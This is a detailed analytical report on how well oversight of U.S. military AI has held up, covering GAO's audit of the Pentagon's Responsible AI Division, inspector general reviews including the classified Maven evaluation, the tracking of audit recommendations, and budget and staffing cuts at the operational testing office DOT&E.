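Besides the generative AI toolkit, the competing work that CDAO officials blamed for the lapse included a government-wide effort on managing AI risk, according to EconoTimes. *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the Responsible AI chief, offers some outside support for this explanation. It credits his division with the department's policy on generative AI and with red teaming, or attacking advanced models to find their weaknesses, and describes him as chairing a White House working group on meeting federal AI risk requirements. The biography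 doesn't confirm the officials' account, since it doesn't date most of this work and people write such pages to list achievements. If the explanation is true, it is also an admission that the people responsible for the forum lacked the capacity to keep it going alongside their other duties.

It is less clear why the council came back. It resumed in August 2025, the month GAO's survey closed and almost a year into the audit, so the auditors' questions may have prompted the first meeting. CDAO also moved within the department that month, and its new supervisors may have wanted the council running. If officials revived it to satisfy the auditors, they have less reason to keep it going now that the audit is over. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO as saying the council is "at risk of lapsing again" as long as it has no charter.

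### Three filled posts out of ten

The staffing figure has been repeated most widely, with some loss of precision. The ten posts belong to the Responsible AI Division, one of three offices inside CDAO that GAO describes as playing significant roles in the responsible use of AI. Oliverio's summary places the posts in the Pentagon office "tapped in 2022" to oversee that use. Readers could easily take this to mean CDAO as a whole and conclude that it consists of three people. The other two offices are a Policy Branch, which tests AI use cases against existing policy to find gaps and risks, and a Capabilities and Development Branch, which is supposed to collect and share lessons from across the department. CDAO officials described much of what these two branches contribute as plans.

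Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. Because this remit is mixed, a filled post in the division is not necessarily devoted to checking AI systems.

Still, three filled posts out of ten is low. The 2023 memorandum that authorized the posts called for expertise in systems engineering, program management and AI ethics. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO did not identify which seven were vacant, so readers cannot tell from the audit whether the division still has an ethicist. Czyz told NPR that three was "a very small number of folks" for a responsibility that spans the whole department.

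Public sources do not show whether three is a decrease, because they do not give the division's earlier headcount. An organization chart from CDAO (2025), dated February 13, 2025, lists Responsible AI as a unit but gives no staff numbers. The Potomac Officers Club's *Acting Chief of Responsible AI (RAI)*, an undated biography, mentions Johnson's "team" but not its size. A Department of Defense statement on its AI work up to 2024 lists products, including testing software and guidelines for generative AI, but no staff numbers. In 2025, DefenseScoop reported that officials expected CDAO might merge with other defense organizations, while the Department of Government Efficiency was pushing to shrink the federal workforce. This makes departures plausible, but confirming a decrease would require an earlier count of the division's staff.

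Johnson's job title may be weak evidence that the division is not being dismantled. The Potomac Officers Club's biography, which uses the name Department of Defense, calls him the acting chief, while the National Cryptologic Foundation's, which uses Department of War, calls him the chief. If the second page is newer, the division gained a permanent chief, which would be odd if it were being dismantled. But neither page has a date, so they don't show whether the appointment came before or after January 2025.

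The claim that staffing eroded is therefore unproven. The division may have had eight or nine people in 2024 and lost most of them. Or the department may have authorized ten posts in 2023 and never filled more than three or four, in which case two successive administrations failed to staff the office. Bureaucracy Times correctly uses "70 percent" for the vacancy rate, but a careless retelling could turn it into a 70 percent staff cut.

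Officials attribute the vacancies to the restructuring after CDAO's move, which the deputy secretary ordered on August 14, 2025 (CDAO, 2025). That restructuring can explain why vacancies will last, but it began too late to explain why any post authorized in 2023 was empty in 2024.

NPR's story also quotes a January speech in which Hegseth called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. He was almost certainly using "staffing" in the Pentagon sense of sending a document around the offices for comment. The quote's placement beside a passage on unfilled jobs can make it look like a motive for leaving them unfilled. The speech is better evidence of impatience with committees, which would include the Working Council, than of a decision about hiring.

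### Ten use cases out of at least 378

GAO warns readers not to generalize from the ten cases in the survey, which make up less than 3 percent of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026. The true share is probably smaller. CDAO officials told GAO that the real total was probably higher and that they were seeking more information. GAO also found in an earlier report that the department's AI inventory at that time left out classified activities.

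Even if GAO had chosen the cases at random, there would be too few to give a precise estimate for the whole department. If 4 of 10 randomly chosen use cases had no matching requirements, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the department would run from about 12 to 74 percent. GAO did not aim for a random sample, so even that wide range does not apply. A headline such as "40 percent of Pentagon AI ignores safety rules" would imply about 150 systems that nobody has examined.

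Ten cases can refute a claim about every case. If an official announced that all military AI projects build Responsible AI into their requirements, one honest "no" from a program office would disprove it, and GAO collected four. The survey is strongest against continuity claims when they are universal, like this one. It is weaker support for claims of erosion, because no earlier survey shows how the same offices would have answered in 2023 or 2024.

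The meaning of the answers also depends on the questions, and news outlets describe the result on requirements differently. NPR reports that four officials said the requirements for their projects were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could suggest that the requirements conflict with the tenets. EconoTimes reports that the four said no requirements for their use case matched the tenets, which suggests that nobody had written any on the subject. That would be a less serious failing, and it fits the tenet on requirements validation better. The tenet, as MeriTalk reproduces it, is to incorporate Responsible AI into "all applicable AI requirements". A requirement here is a formal statement of what a system has to do. Projects at an early stage may not have many yet, and Czyz told NPR that some of the ten projects were at that stage. An office may also require reliability or human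 control without using the Responsible AI label.

Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, three did not know, and none said no. The seven were predicting what would happen on their own projects, and officials have every reason to predict monitoring. The three "don't know" answers are more informative. The tenet on warfighter trust calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, yet these three officials, who are responsible for AI systems, had at least not seen a settled plan for it. Their answers fall well short of showing that the systems will go unmonitored.

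Six offices had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment, and four had not. The four deserve more attention, since they may have harmless or immature systems, or may not have looked for risks. Any AI that picks out targets or processes surveillance carries some risk, which a careful office should identify. NPR nevertheless leads its account of the survey with the six, as though they were the bad news. If a repeat of the survey found that only two offices had identified risks, that would be a reason for concern.

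Four of the ten cases had no matching requirements, and three had uncertain monitoring. The same office may have given both answers, so between four and seven of the ten had at least one of the two problems.

The results on governance look better. Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its use case. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. So at least two had at least begun to create a body without taking any steps in their guidance to give it activities. Among the other seven, a component that has "taken steps" may have finished the work or barely started.

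Some of the written responses are more useful than the totals. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force reported that industry partners' models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. This conflicts with the department's own principle of traceability. At least one component therefore faced an obstacle that hiring more headquarters staff would not remove, because the vendor held the missing information.

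Other respondents told GAO that better access to expertise on the guidelines, or to staff who know them, would help them build AI responsibly, NPR reports. This is some of the best public evidence that the vacancies matter outside headquarters, although survey respondents usually say they would welcome more help.

The survey can't show the effects of CDAO's move, the January 2026 strategy or NSPM-11. It closed the day the deputy secretary ordered the move, and the other two came later. Respondents answered while the Working Council was dormant or just reviving. NPR's headline, that the department doesn't always follow its guidelines, is a fair statement about mid-2025. The survey is more valuable as a baseline. If GAO asked the same ten components the same questions again, the comparison would be the first direct public evidence of how practice had changed under the new strategy, at least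 in those components.

### The recommendations and what closing them would prove

GAO recommended to the Secretary of Defense that CDAO give the council a charter that sets its roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that CDAO address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The DoD Office of Inspector General had already found in November 2024 that CDAO's own roles were unclear to the people who had to work with it.

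The department agreed with both new recommendations in an email. This is mild evidence that the findings are accurate, since an agency will usually object if it thinks auditors have miscounted its staff. It is poor evidence that the department will carry out the recommendations, because CDAO officials had told the same auditors that they did not expect to fill the posts.

A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the department had not made the changes as of October 22. That was eight days after publication, too soon to treat the inaction as a refusal. EconoTimes reported two days later that GAO still listed both recommendations as open and had set no completion date. GAO changes the status only after it confirms what an agency did, so a recommendation can stay open after the work is finished.

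Once GAO closed the two recommendations, the one on the charter would be easier to check than the one on the workforce. A charter contains a meeting schedule, which would give auditors a fixed standard for spotting the next lapse. The workforce recommendation is looser because it is to address needs, not to hire seven people. The department might satisfy it by borrowing staff from elsewhere, handing some of the division's duties to another office, or deciding that the division needs only five posts. An observer who saw that recommendation marked as closed would still need to find out how many people work in the division.

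## Reading inspector general reports and older audit recommendations

GAO took most of the measurements in its October audit only once, so an observer needs an earlier measurement to show that something changed. The department's inspector general published one in November 2024, two months before the administration changed. GAO's older audits provide more, because GAO updates the status of their recommendations on a public page for each report.

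### How an inspector general differs from GAO

Unlike GAO, the inspector general works under the general supervision of the secretary whose department the office audits. Federal law normally bars an agency head from preventing the inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit, according to the copy of the Inspector General Act posted by HUD OIG, the housing department's watchdog.

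The Defense Department has an exception under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, which gives the secretary of defense control over any audit or investigation that requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may forbid the inspector general to begin or finish such work, or to see the information, after determining that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. Software that finds targets in surveillance imagery could easily count as an intelligence matter, so this power probably covers much of the military AI that worries critics most.

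When the secretary uses this power, the inspector general must report it to the armed services and oversight committees within 30 days, and the secretary must send them the reasons within another 30. The provision doesn't require anyone to publish either statement, so the lack of a public one doesn't prove that no secretary has used the power.

GAO and the inspector general can both see classified material. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), a report on how agencies buy AI, GAO's auditors chose their military cases, with help from officials, from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. But the department influences how much of both watchdogs' work the public can read. GAO's March 2022 report on AI strategy is the public version of a sensitive February 2022 report and omits information the department deemed sensitive. The inspector general's May 2026 report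 on civilian harm is unclassified but has gaps where the department marked information as not releasable outside the executive branch.

President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025. His successor, Platte Moring, took over on December 22, 2025, according to DoD OIG's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General* (2025). Moring was previously a deputy general counsel in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, as ExecutiveGov's *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General* notes. Just Security reports concerns that Moring's actions and past affiliation with the Trump administration may mean the office is not truly independent.

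*Pentagon Getting First Senate-Confirmed Watchdog in 7 Years* (2022) reports that the office had no Senate-confirmed head from January 2016 until Storch's confirmation in late 2022, and that Trump pushed out an acting head, Glenn Fine, in April 2020. A vacancy of under a year is therefore not unusual for this office. Storch's dismissal is a better reason for concern, because anyone who now holds the job knows how he lost it. Still, the office under Moring has published a report finding that the department may be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. That report is evidence only about what the office releases, because outsiders can't see which evaluations it decided not to start.

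Inspectors general sometimes address interference directly in the reports they send Congress twice a year. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the military, has its own inspector general. That office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for April to September 2025 opens by stating that the office experienced no attempts by the agency to interfere with its independence. In the opening message of the next report, the office thanks the agency's leaders for their cooperation but doesn't repeat the statement. The omission is a reason to check the rest of that report and ask the office why the statement was left out, but it is not evidence of interference.

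### A baseline from 2024

DoD OIG's November 2024 evaluation of AI governance and acquisition at CDAO, numbered DODIG-2025-039, covers less than its title suggests. The evaluators planned to examine CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy and how it bought and developed AI products. After finding that the policy work needed attention, they dropped the review of buying and development and said they would consider it later. They interviewed officials and read documents until June 2024 but did not test any AI systems.

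They found two sets of documents overdue. The first was the department's AI policy. In February 2022 the deputy secretary had ordered a directive setting out CDAO's role, due that June. Two years later the directive and the instruction meant to accompany it were both still drafts. Officials blamed the coordination required and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policies. CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, and so about where their responsibilities overlapped. More than 60 official documents still formally belonged to the four organizations that had merged into CDAO, and the two drafts dealt with only six of them.

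The other overdue document was a plan for carrying out the department's November 2023 AI strategy. CDAO disputed this finding. Its acting policy deputy replied that guidance for carrying out the strategy already existed, that staff had followed it for months and that it needed no formal signature. The deputy wrote that the guidance was distributed in March 2023, eight months before the strategy came out, but GAO gives the date as March 2024, so the year in the reply is probably wrong.

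The evaluators made two recommendations:

- Recommendation 1.a was to complete and publish the plan. CDAO supplied a final version, and the evaluators marked the recommendation closed in the same report that announced it. By CDAO's own account the guidance was already in use, so closing the recommendation need not have changed anything about how the office worked.
- Recommendation 1.b was to sort out the old documents and approve the directive and the instruction. The evaluators marked it "resolved and open", and said they would close it after verifying that both had been published and defined key AI terms.

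The directive came out that November, according to GAO. In August 2025, when the department moved CDAO under the research under secretary, it ordered an update of the directive. Another directive, on the roles of the military services and defense agencies, was still unpublished that month. It may be the missing instruction under another name.

These findings provide a baseline for June 2024, when the department had finished neither a directive on CDAO's role nor an instruction on AI. The instruction was already missing when the new leadership arrived, so a critic who found it missing in 2026 would be wrong to blame them for removing it. But they did inherit the job of finishing it, and a defender of the department would need to show that they had.

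The 2024 evaluation contains no headcount for the Responsible AI Division and no evidence about whether units tested their systems. It therefore can't serve as a baseline for checking claims that the division's staffing or the units' testing has declined.

### The classified Maven evaluation

Maven, a military AI program begun in 2017, uses computer vision to detect, tag and track objects or people of interest in images and video from aircraft, satellites and other sources. NGA took over the program's imagery work in December 2022. In February 2026, the inspectors general of the department and NGA finished a joint evaluation of how NGA had integrated Maven. The report is classified.

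The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (DODIG-2026-055) lists one open recommendation, with "Report is Classified" in place of its text. (DoW OIG is DoD OIG under the department's secondary name.) An outsider can establish from this entry that the evaluation took place, that it led to a recommendation, and that the recommendation was still open when the entry was last updated. The entry doesn't show whether the evaluators were satisfied or alarmed, because a single recommendation can be trivial or severe, and the classification may reflect the report's subject rather than its findings.

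The other watchdog published more about the same evaluation. NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), covering October 2025 to March 2026, lists it under a different number, OIGA-26-03, and includes an unclassified summary. According to the summary, NGA had made "significant progress" in integrating Maven into its operations and fielding it in accordance with department policies. The evaluators also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritizing and standardizing Maven's current and future AI capabilities and the work of sustaining them. They recommended creating a documented process with milestones.

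The result is good news for the department, but the evaluation was mainly about adoption. Its objective was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven and fielded it to support military missions. The summary gives no error rates, doesn't name the policies that NGA followed, and doesn't discuss misidentified people or whether analysts check the software's output before someone acts on it. Readers therefore can't conclude that the inspector general found Maven safe, or infer from the missing process that the inspector general found it out of control. The missing process still has some bearing on safety, because an AI model's performance can degrade over time, and a plan for sustaining Maven is where an agency might say who will fix the model.

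NGA officials told auditors for GAO's April 2026 purchasing report that the department had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Without clear requirements in the contracts, the officials couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They said they were now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. If that is accurate, this safeguard was getting stronger. But this is the officials' account of their own program, and it isn't specific enough about dates to show whether the improvement began before or after January 2025.

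Inspectors general disclose even less about some projects. NGA OIG lists an alert on the agency's "Support to the Targeting Enterprise", begun in March 2026. The alert's background and objective are both classified. On June 8, DoW OIG (2026) added an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" to its list of announcements, and that objective is also classified. Neither entry shows whether AI is involved. The entries are mostly useful to outsiders for their titles, numbers and dates, which make it possible to recognize the projects if a summary, a hearing or a later report mentions them.

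### The follow-up announced in June 2026

On June 29, 2026, the inspector general's office told the department that it was starting an evaluation to determine the status of open recommendations on carrying out AI policy and procedures. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the memorandum announcing the work, lists five earlier reports. Two are the November 2024 evaluation of CDAO and the Maven evaluation. A third, from August 2023, is classified and concerns intelligence agencies' use of human language technology. The other two are about quantum technologies.

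The list also suggests which of the two recommendations from November 2024 remained open. The inspector general had closed one in the report itself, so the one on the directive and the instruction was presumably still open 19 months later.

A news search covering September to early December 2026 found no results from the follow-up. The results should show whether the department did what the earlier evaluators asked. They may not reveal much about the disputed safeguards, because the objective doesn't mention the senior review of autonomous weapons or the staffing of Responsible AI, though the inspector general can still revise it. Two of the five reports are classified, so some of the results may be too.

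### A plan on paper and its execution

The clearest inspector general finding about a decline since January 2025 concerns the department's plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm in military operations, whether or not they use AI. The department adopted the plan in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. DoW OIG (2026), in report DOWIG-2026-084, compared the plan with what the department had done.

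By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, and none was fully complete by the deadline. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed major changes to the program. The secretary of war had not announced a decision by April 2026, but military organizations had acted without waiting for one. They ended funding for a civilian harm database that had been on track for initial use in October 2025, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the dedicated staff. An official at one combatant command said it had largely shed its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025.

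This meets the test for erosion of capacity because the evaluators described the same program before and after, with dates, while the department's written policy on civilian harm remained in place. They also recorded shortfalls that predate the current leadership. For example, fifteen organizations had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024.

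The evaluators concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy or with the federal law that requires it to have one. Just Security went further, writing that the report reveals that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. Dropping the "may" would overstate the inspector general's finding. However, a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection center told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The former official knew the program from the inside and had reason to defend it, so the criticism is worth following up but doesn't replace the evaluators' finding.

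This shows that the department can let a program's capacity collapse without canceling the policy the program serves, so it is reasonable to check for the same pattern elsewhere. There is no evidence here that AI safeguards declined in the same way.

### Following a recommendation over time

A recommendation is useful to an outsider because an auditor has written down what was wrong and will come back to it. The two watchdogs label its progress differently:

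| Label | Used by | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | Inspector general | Managers have not agreed to act, or have not proposed anything that would address the recommendation |
| Resolved | Inspector general | Managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable fix, but the work may not be finished |
| Closed | Inspector general | The office has verified that managers carried out the agreed actions |
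| Open | GAO | GAO has not confirmed enough action to close it |
| Open – Partially Addressed | GAO | GAO has credited some of the action it wanted |
| Closed – Implemented | GAO | GAO accepts that the department's actions meet the intent |

"Resolved" is the most confusing label in these reports because it may mean just that managers have promised to fix a problem, not that they have fixed it. Both recommendations in the civilian harm report are "unresolved," which is worse. The under secretary for policy partially agreed with the first but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law.

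An observer can track a recommendation by recording its exact wording, its status and the date of that status every few months. Saving dated copies matters because GAO updates its pages in place. Searching by report number is safer than searching by title, since the inspector general's press release on DODIG-2025-039 gives the report a different title from the one on its cover. The prefix on report numbers changed from DODIG to DOWIG during 2026.

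Applied to the main AI recommendations, the method gives this record:

| Source and date | What the department should do | Latest detail on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| GAO-22-105834, March 2022 | Define who does what when organizations collaborate on AI | Open; the directive on roles was unpublished in August 2025 |
| GAO-24-105645, December 2023 | Assign responsibility for identifying the AI workforce | Open; the department's own target is March 2027 |
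| GAO-24-105645, December 2023 | Set a timeline for that work | Open; the department planned to label AI jobs in its records by September 2026 |
| GAO-24-105645, December 2023 | Make its personnel plan consistent with its other plans on AI staff | Partially addressed |
| DODIG-2025-039, November 2024 | Approve the directive and instruction on AI | Resolved and open; apparently still open in June 2026 |
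| GAO-26-107859, April 2026 | Require officials to collect lessons from buying AI | Open; the department agreed |

Most of these problems predate the current administration, so the fact that they remain open is evidence of a persistent weakness rather than a new one. According to the workforce entries, the department sent GAO a plan for fixing the problems in August 2024 and had provided nothing further by September 2025, a period that spans the change of administration. The target date for labeling jobs has now passed, so an observer can ask the department whether it finished.

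The recommendation on collaboration stayed open even after the department issued CDAO's directive, because GAO was waiting for a second document.

Closure is easier to misread. GAO has closed six of the seven recommendations in its March 2022 report as implemented, most of them on the basis of a document. For example, GAO had recommended guidance to establish common terms for AI, and it closed that recommendation after CDAO issued a memorandum on terminology in September 2023. Yet on the page for its workforce audit, GAO recorded that the department's plans still used inconsistent terms for AI staff. The two entries are compatible because the department had issued the guidance but its planners had not consistently followed it.

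In another of the six recommendations, GAO asked for a roadmap for building a complete inventory of AI activities. The department produced one and GAO closed the recommendation, but in 2026 CDAO officials still thought their count of 378 uses was probably too low. In a third, GAO asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department later dropped the platform, but GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented because the department had drawn up a roadmap and adopted alternatives meant to meet the same need.

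GAO had recommended guidance and roadmaps, and the department supplied them or something GAO considered equivalent, so GAO had reason to close the recommendations. But "implemented" does not necessarily mean that people now work differently. The verb in a recommendation usually shows how much its closure will prove. If an auditor asks an office to "issue", "develop" or "update" something, a document may be enough to close the recommendation, and judging practice will require other evidence.

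Readers can apply this to GAO's 2026 recommendation on purchasing before the outcome is known. The auditors looked closely at 13 AI purchases across four agencies, including Maven and three other military projects, and found that none of the agencies required staff to record what they had learned. Those lessons could include which contract terms secure proper testing. The Pathway had already called for a purchasing toolkit with standard contract language on testing and monitoring. More than three years later, in September 2025, the toolkit was reportedly still in development.

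GAO recommended that the department update its policies to require officials to collect such lessons and submit them to a government-wide repository. GAO could close the recommendation based on a revised policy alone. Evidence of practice would include how many entries the department had submitted, which programs they came from, and whether later contracts used the testing terms recommended in the entries.

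## Using budget and staffing data to measure capacity

Outsiders can use published budgets, memos and audits to do some of the counting that the civilian harm evaluators did inside the department. The fullest record is on DOT&E, whose capacity directly affects an AI safeguard, its evaluation of the autonomous weapons it oversees.

### Where the figures come from

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists how much the department requested for each research, development and testing line in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, along with figures for the two previous years. Longer volumes called justification books explain what each line pays for and may include plans for later years. One from March 2024, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense*, shows a plan to spend $137.8 million on DOT&E's main testing line in fiscal 2027. The department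 eventually requested $101.4 million, so in 2024 it had not planned a cut that deep.

Congress then appropriates an amount, which may differ from the request. Officials can later move money between budget lines, though larger transfers need approval from the defense committees. The fiscal 2026 guidance, which the Senate Appropriations Committee posted, sets the threshold at $15 million. The Department of War's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) sets the baseline amounts for measuring these transfers.

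The White House budget office must also release the money. OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide* reproduces one of these releases, and its fiscal 2026 total of $35,010,875,000 matches the department's table.

Spending comes last, often years later. Officials obligate money when they sign a contract and pay it out as the work is done. According to the White House budget appendix (2026), the Army paid out about $3.7 billion for aircraft in fiscal 2025, but only $404 million of that came from that year's new discretionary funds.

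Column headings can make these stages hard to tell apart. The department's table gives DOT&E's fiscal 2025 "actuals" as $348,709,000. The previous year's table, from the Department of Defense, gives the same figure as the amount Congress had provided. The "actuals" therefore seem to show the money available to DOT&E rather than what it spent in a year when it lost most of its civilian posts.

Staffing figures can also mislead. An authorized post is a job an office may fill, whether or not anyone holds it. The budget appendix counts full-time equivalents, which measure hours worked over a year, so an office that lost half its people halfway through the year would show a fall of only a quarter. Federal workforce data are usually too coarse to isolate a small office. For example, the appendix gives 101,878 full-time equivalents for the Navy's main operating account. The best sources on an office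 the size of DOT&E are reorganization memos, which set out what leaders intended, and audits of what happened afterward.

### DOT&E's staff before and after the cut

In a memo signed on May 27, 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 15 military staff and 30 civilian posts, with at most one senior executive among the civilians. Civilians on the military services' payrolls had to return to those services. Contracting officers had seven days to end all contracts that supplied staff to the office. DOT&E could request new support only after 60 days, subject to the deputy secretary's review.

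GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, 2026, gives the authorized civilian posts by area. The totals are sums of its rows.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
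| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different starting points. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), reporting on the same audit, lists 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Depending on the starting point, the cut to 30 civilian posts was 76, 72, 66 or 63 percent. The official's "more than 50%" is also defensible because it includes military staff, who were due to increase from 12 to 15.

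The gap between 126 and 89 may come from abolished units that have no row in the table. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that two directorates disappeared, including one that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Until someone reconciles the two totals, the safest comparison takes both figures from the table, which shows that authorized civilian posts fell by about half between May 2025 and January 2026, after a deeper initial cut.

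DOT&E's staff cut was far larger than the department-wide reduction, which was about 10 percent of civilians in 2025, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). Given the size of that difference and a memo aimed at one office, the cut cannot have been merely DOT&E's share of a wider reduction.

### The budget fell later than the staff

| DOT&E's account, $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 enacted | Fiscal 2027 request |
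|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | None |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

Live fire testing means firing real munitions at a system to see whether it survives, or firing a weapon to see whether it is lethal enough.

Congress gave DOT&E $336.7 million in fiscal 2024, so its funding was nearly level for three years. An observer who looked only at appropriations would have seen a 4 percent dip in fiscal 2026 and missed the staff cut. An August 2026 letter from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) attributes a "budgetary reduction of almost 80 percent" to the reorganization. The fiscal 2026 appropriation shows no such reduction, and the fiscal 2027 request is 67 percent below that appropriation.

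Budget requests are also poor predictors of what Congress will enact. For fiscal 2026, the department requested $318.1 million in ordinary funds and another $98 million through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. Congress enacted $18 million more than the ordinary request, but the department's later table shows none of the $98 million. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress also told the secretary to request enough for DOT&E to perform its legal duties. In their letter, the lawmakers argue that the department isn't meeting that requirement. The fiscal 2027 request is good evidence of the department's intentions, but Congress had not passed that year's defense appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request in summer 2026.

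### Whether the duties moved or lapsed

Hegseth's memo justified the cut by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E. It projected savings of more than $300 million a year. In a video that DefenseScoop covered, he said the aim was to get troops what they need faster. He told a Senate hearing in June 2025 that redundant decision-making had caused years of unnecessary delay, according to Global Defence Technology's *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. Reporters had suggested that DOT&E provoked the cut by deciding to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system. Hegseth replied that the concerns were not specific to that program.

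The projected $300 million in savings cannot have come mainly from salaries, since that would be over $3 million for each of the 96 authorized posts cut. Most of the money must have been for contracts and test work. The fiscal 2027 request is $236 million below the fiscal 2025 figure, a smaller reduction than projected.

If the functions were redundant, some other office should be performing them, and there is partial evidence of this for live fire testing. The fiscal 2027 request has a new $9 million "Live Fire Testing" line under the Office of the Secretary, with the same number as DOT&E's line but a different suffix. Someone tracking only DOT&E's account would miss it. Live fire funding across both lines still falls from $108.1 million to $20 million. The department's line for developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being designed, stays flat at about $35 million,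 so the work doesn't seem to have moved there. A fund for test ranges and equipment grows by 43 percent, but that doesn't replace the people who judge the test results.

The services may have taken over some of the work along with their returning staff, although Hegseth let them decide which of those posts to keep. Any work they took over would be less independent, because the services also buy the weapons.

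DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous three years. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programs in May 2025 and that 90 were removed after the order, but this would leave 83, which is incorrect. Programs left the list because testing had finished, because the department had canceled them or merged them with others, or because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Only removals for the last reason could be a lapse in oversight, and lawmakers were still asking in August 2026 how much the staff cuts had contributed.

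GAO's clearest evidence of lapses concerns access to data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that supplied DOT&E with analysts, held DOT&E's test data, and stopping its contract disrupted access for about two months. Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These officers had an interest in defending their office, but staffing records that GAO judged reliable support their account of the workload. Neither the officers nor GAO identified a weapon that had reached troops with a flaw DOT&E would otherwise have caught.

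DOT&E still assessed test resources for fiscal 2025, including gaps in the ranges needed for long-range weapons. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Former defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cut could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

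In December 2025 GAO found that the department's policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early. Early involvement takes testers' time, and DOT&E now has fewer staff.

The department could make its testing capacity clearer by publishing its own analysis. Bloomberg (2026) reported that appropriators ordered a report, due within two months of the spending bill's signing, that had to include a plan for meeting independent testing requirements. The president signed the bill on February 3, 2026, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, had not submitted the report by May.

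### The $10.6 million for faster programs

In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to increase its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototyping and fielding weapons that skips some of the usual steps. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live fire testing.

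The public record doesn't show how DOT&E spent the money. Research and testing appropriations normally remain available for two years, so some of it may still have been uncommitted when Hegseth ordered the cut in May 2025. DOT&E may instead have hired contract analysts and then lost them. Officials could also have moved the money elsewhere. A transfer of $10.6 million would be below the fiscal 2026 threshold for seeking approval, though the fiscal 2024 rules may have differed or protected this sum specifically. The department's periodic spending reports to the defense committees may show what happened.

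Without an earlier count, the low coverage in 2026 doesn't show whether the money was wasted.

The gap also lets a department cut oversight without breaking a rule. The law requires DOT&E to oversee major programs. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* describes these as programs above certain cost thresholds and any others that DOT&E or the secretary designates. The law doesn't explicitly list middle-tier efforts, so officials can treat overseeing them as one of the "non-statutory" functions that Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to make the requirement explicit. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing for an autonomous weapon that isn't on DOT&E's list, but DOT&E doesn't independently check that testing.

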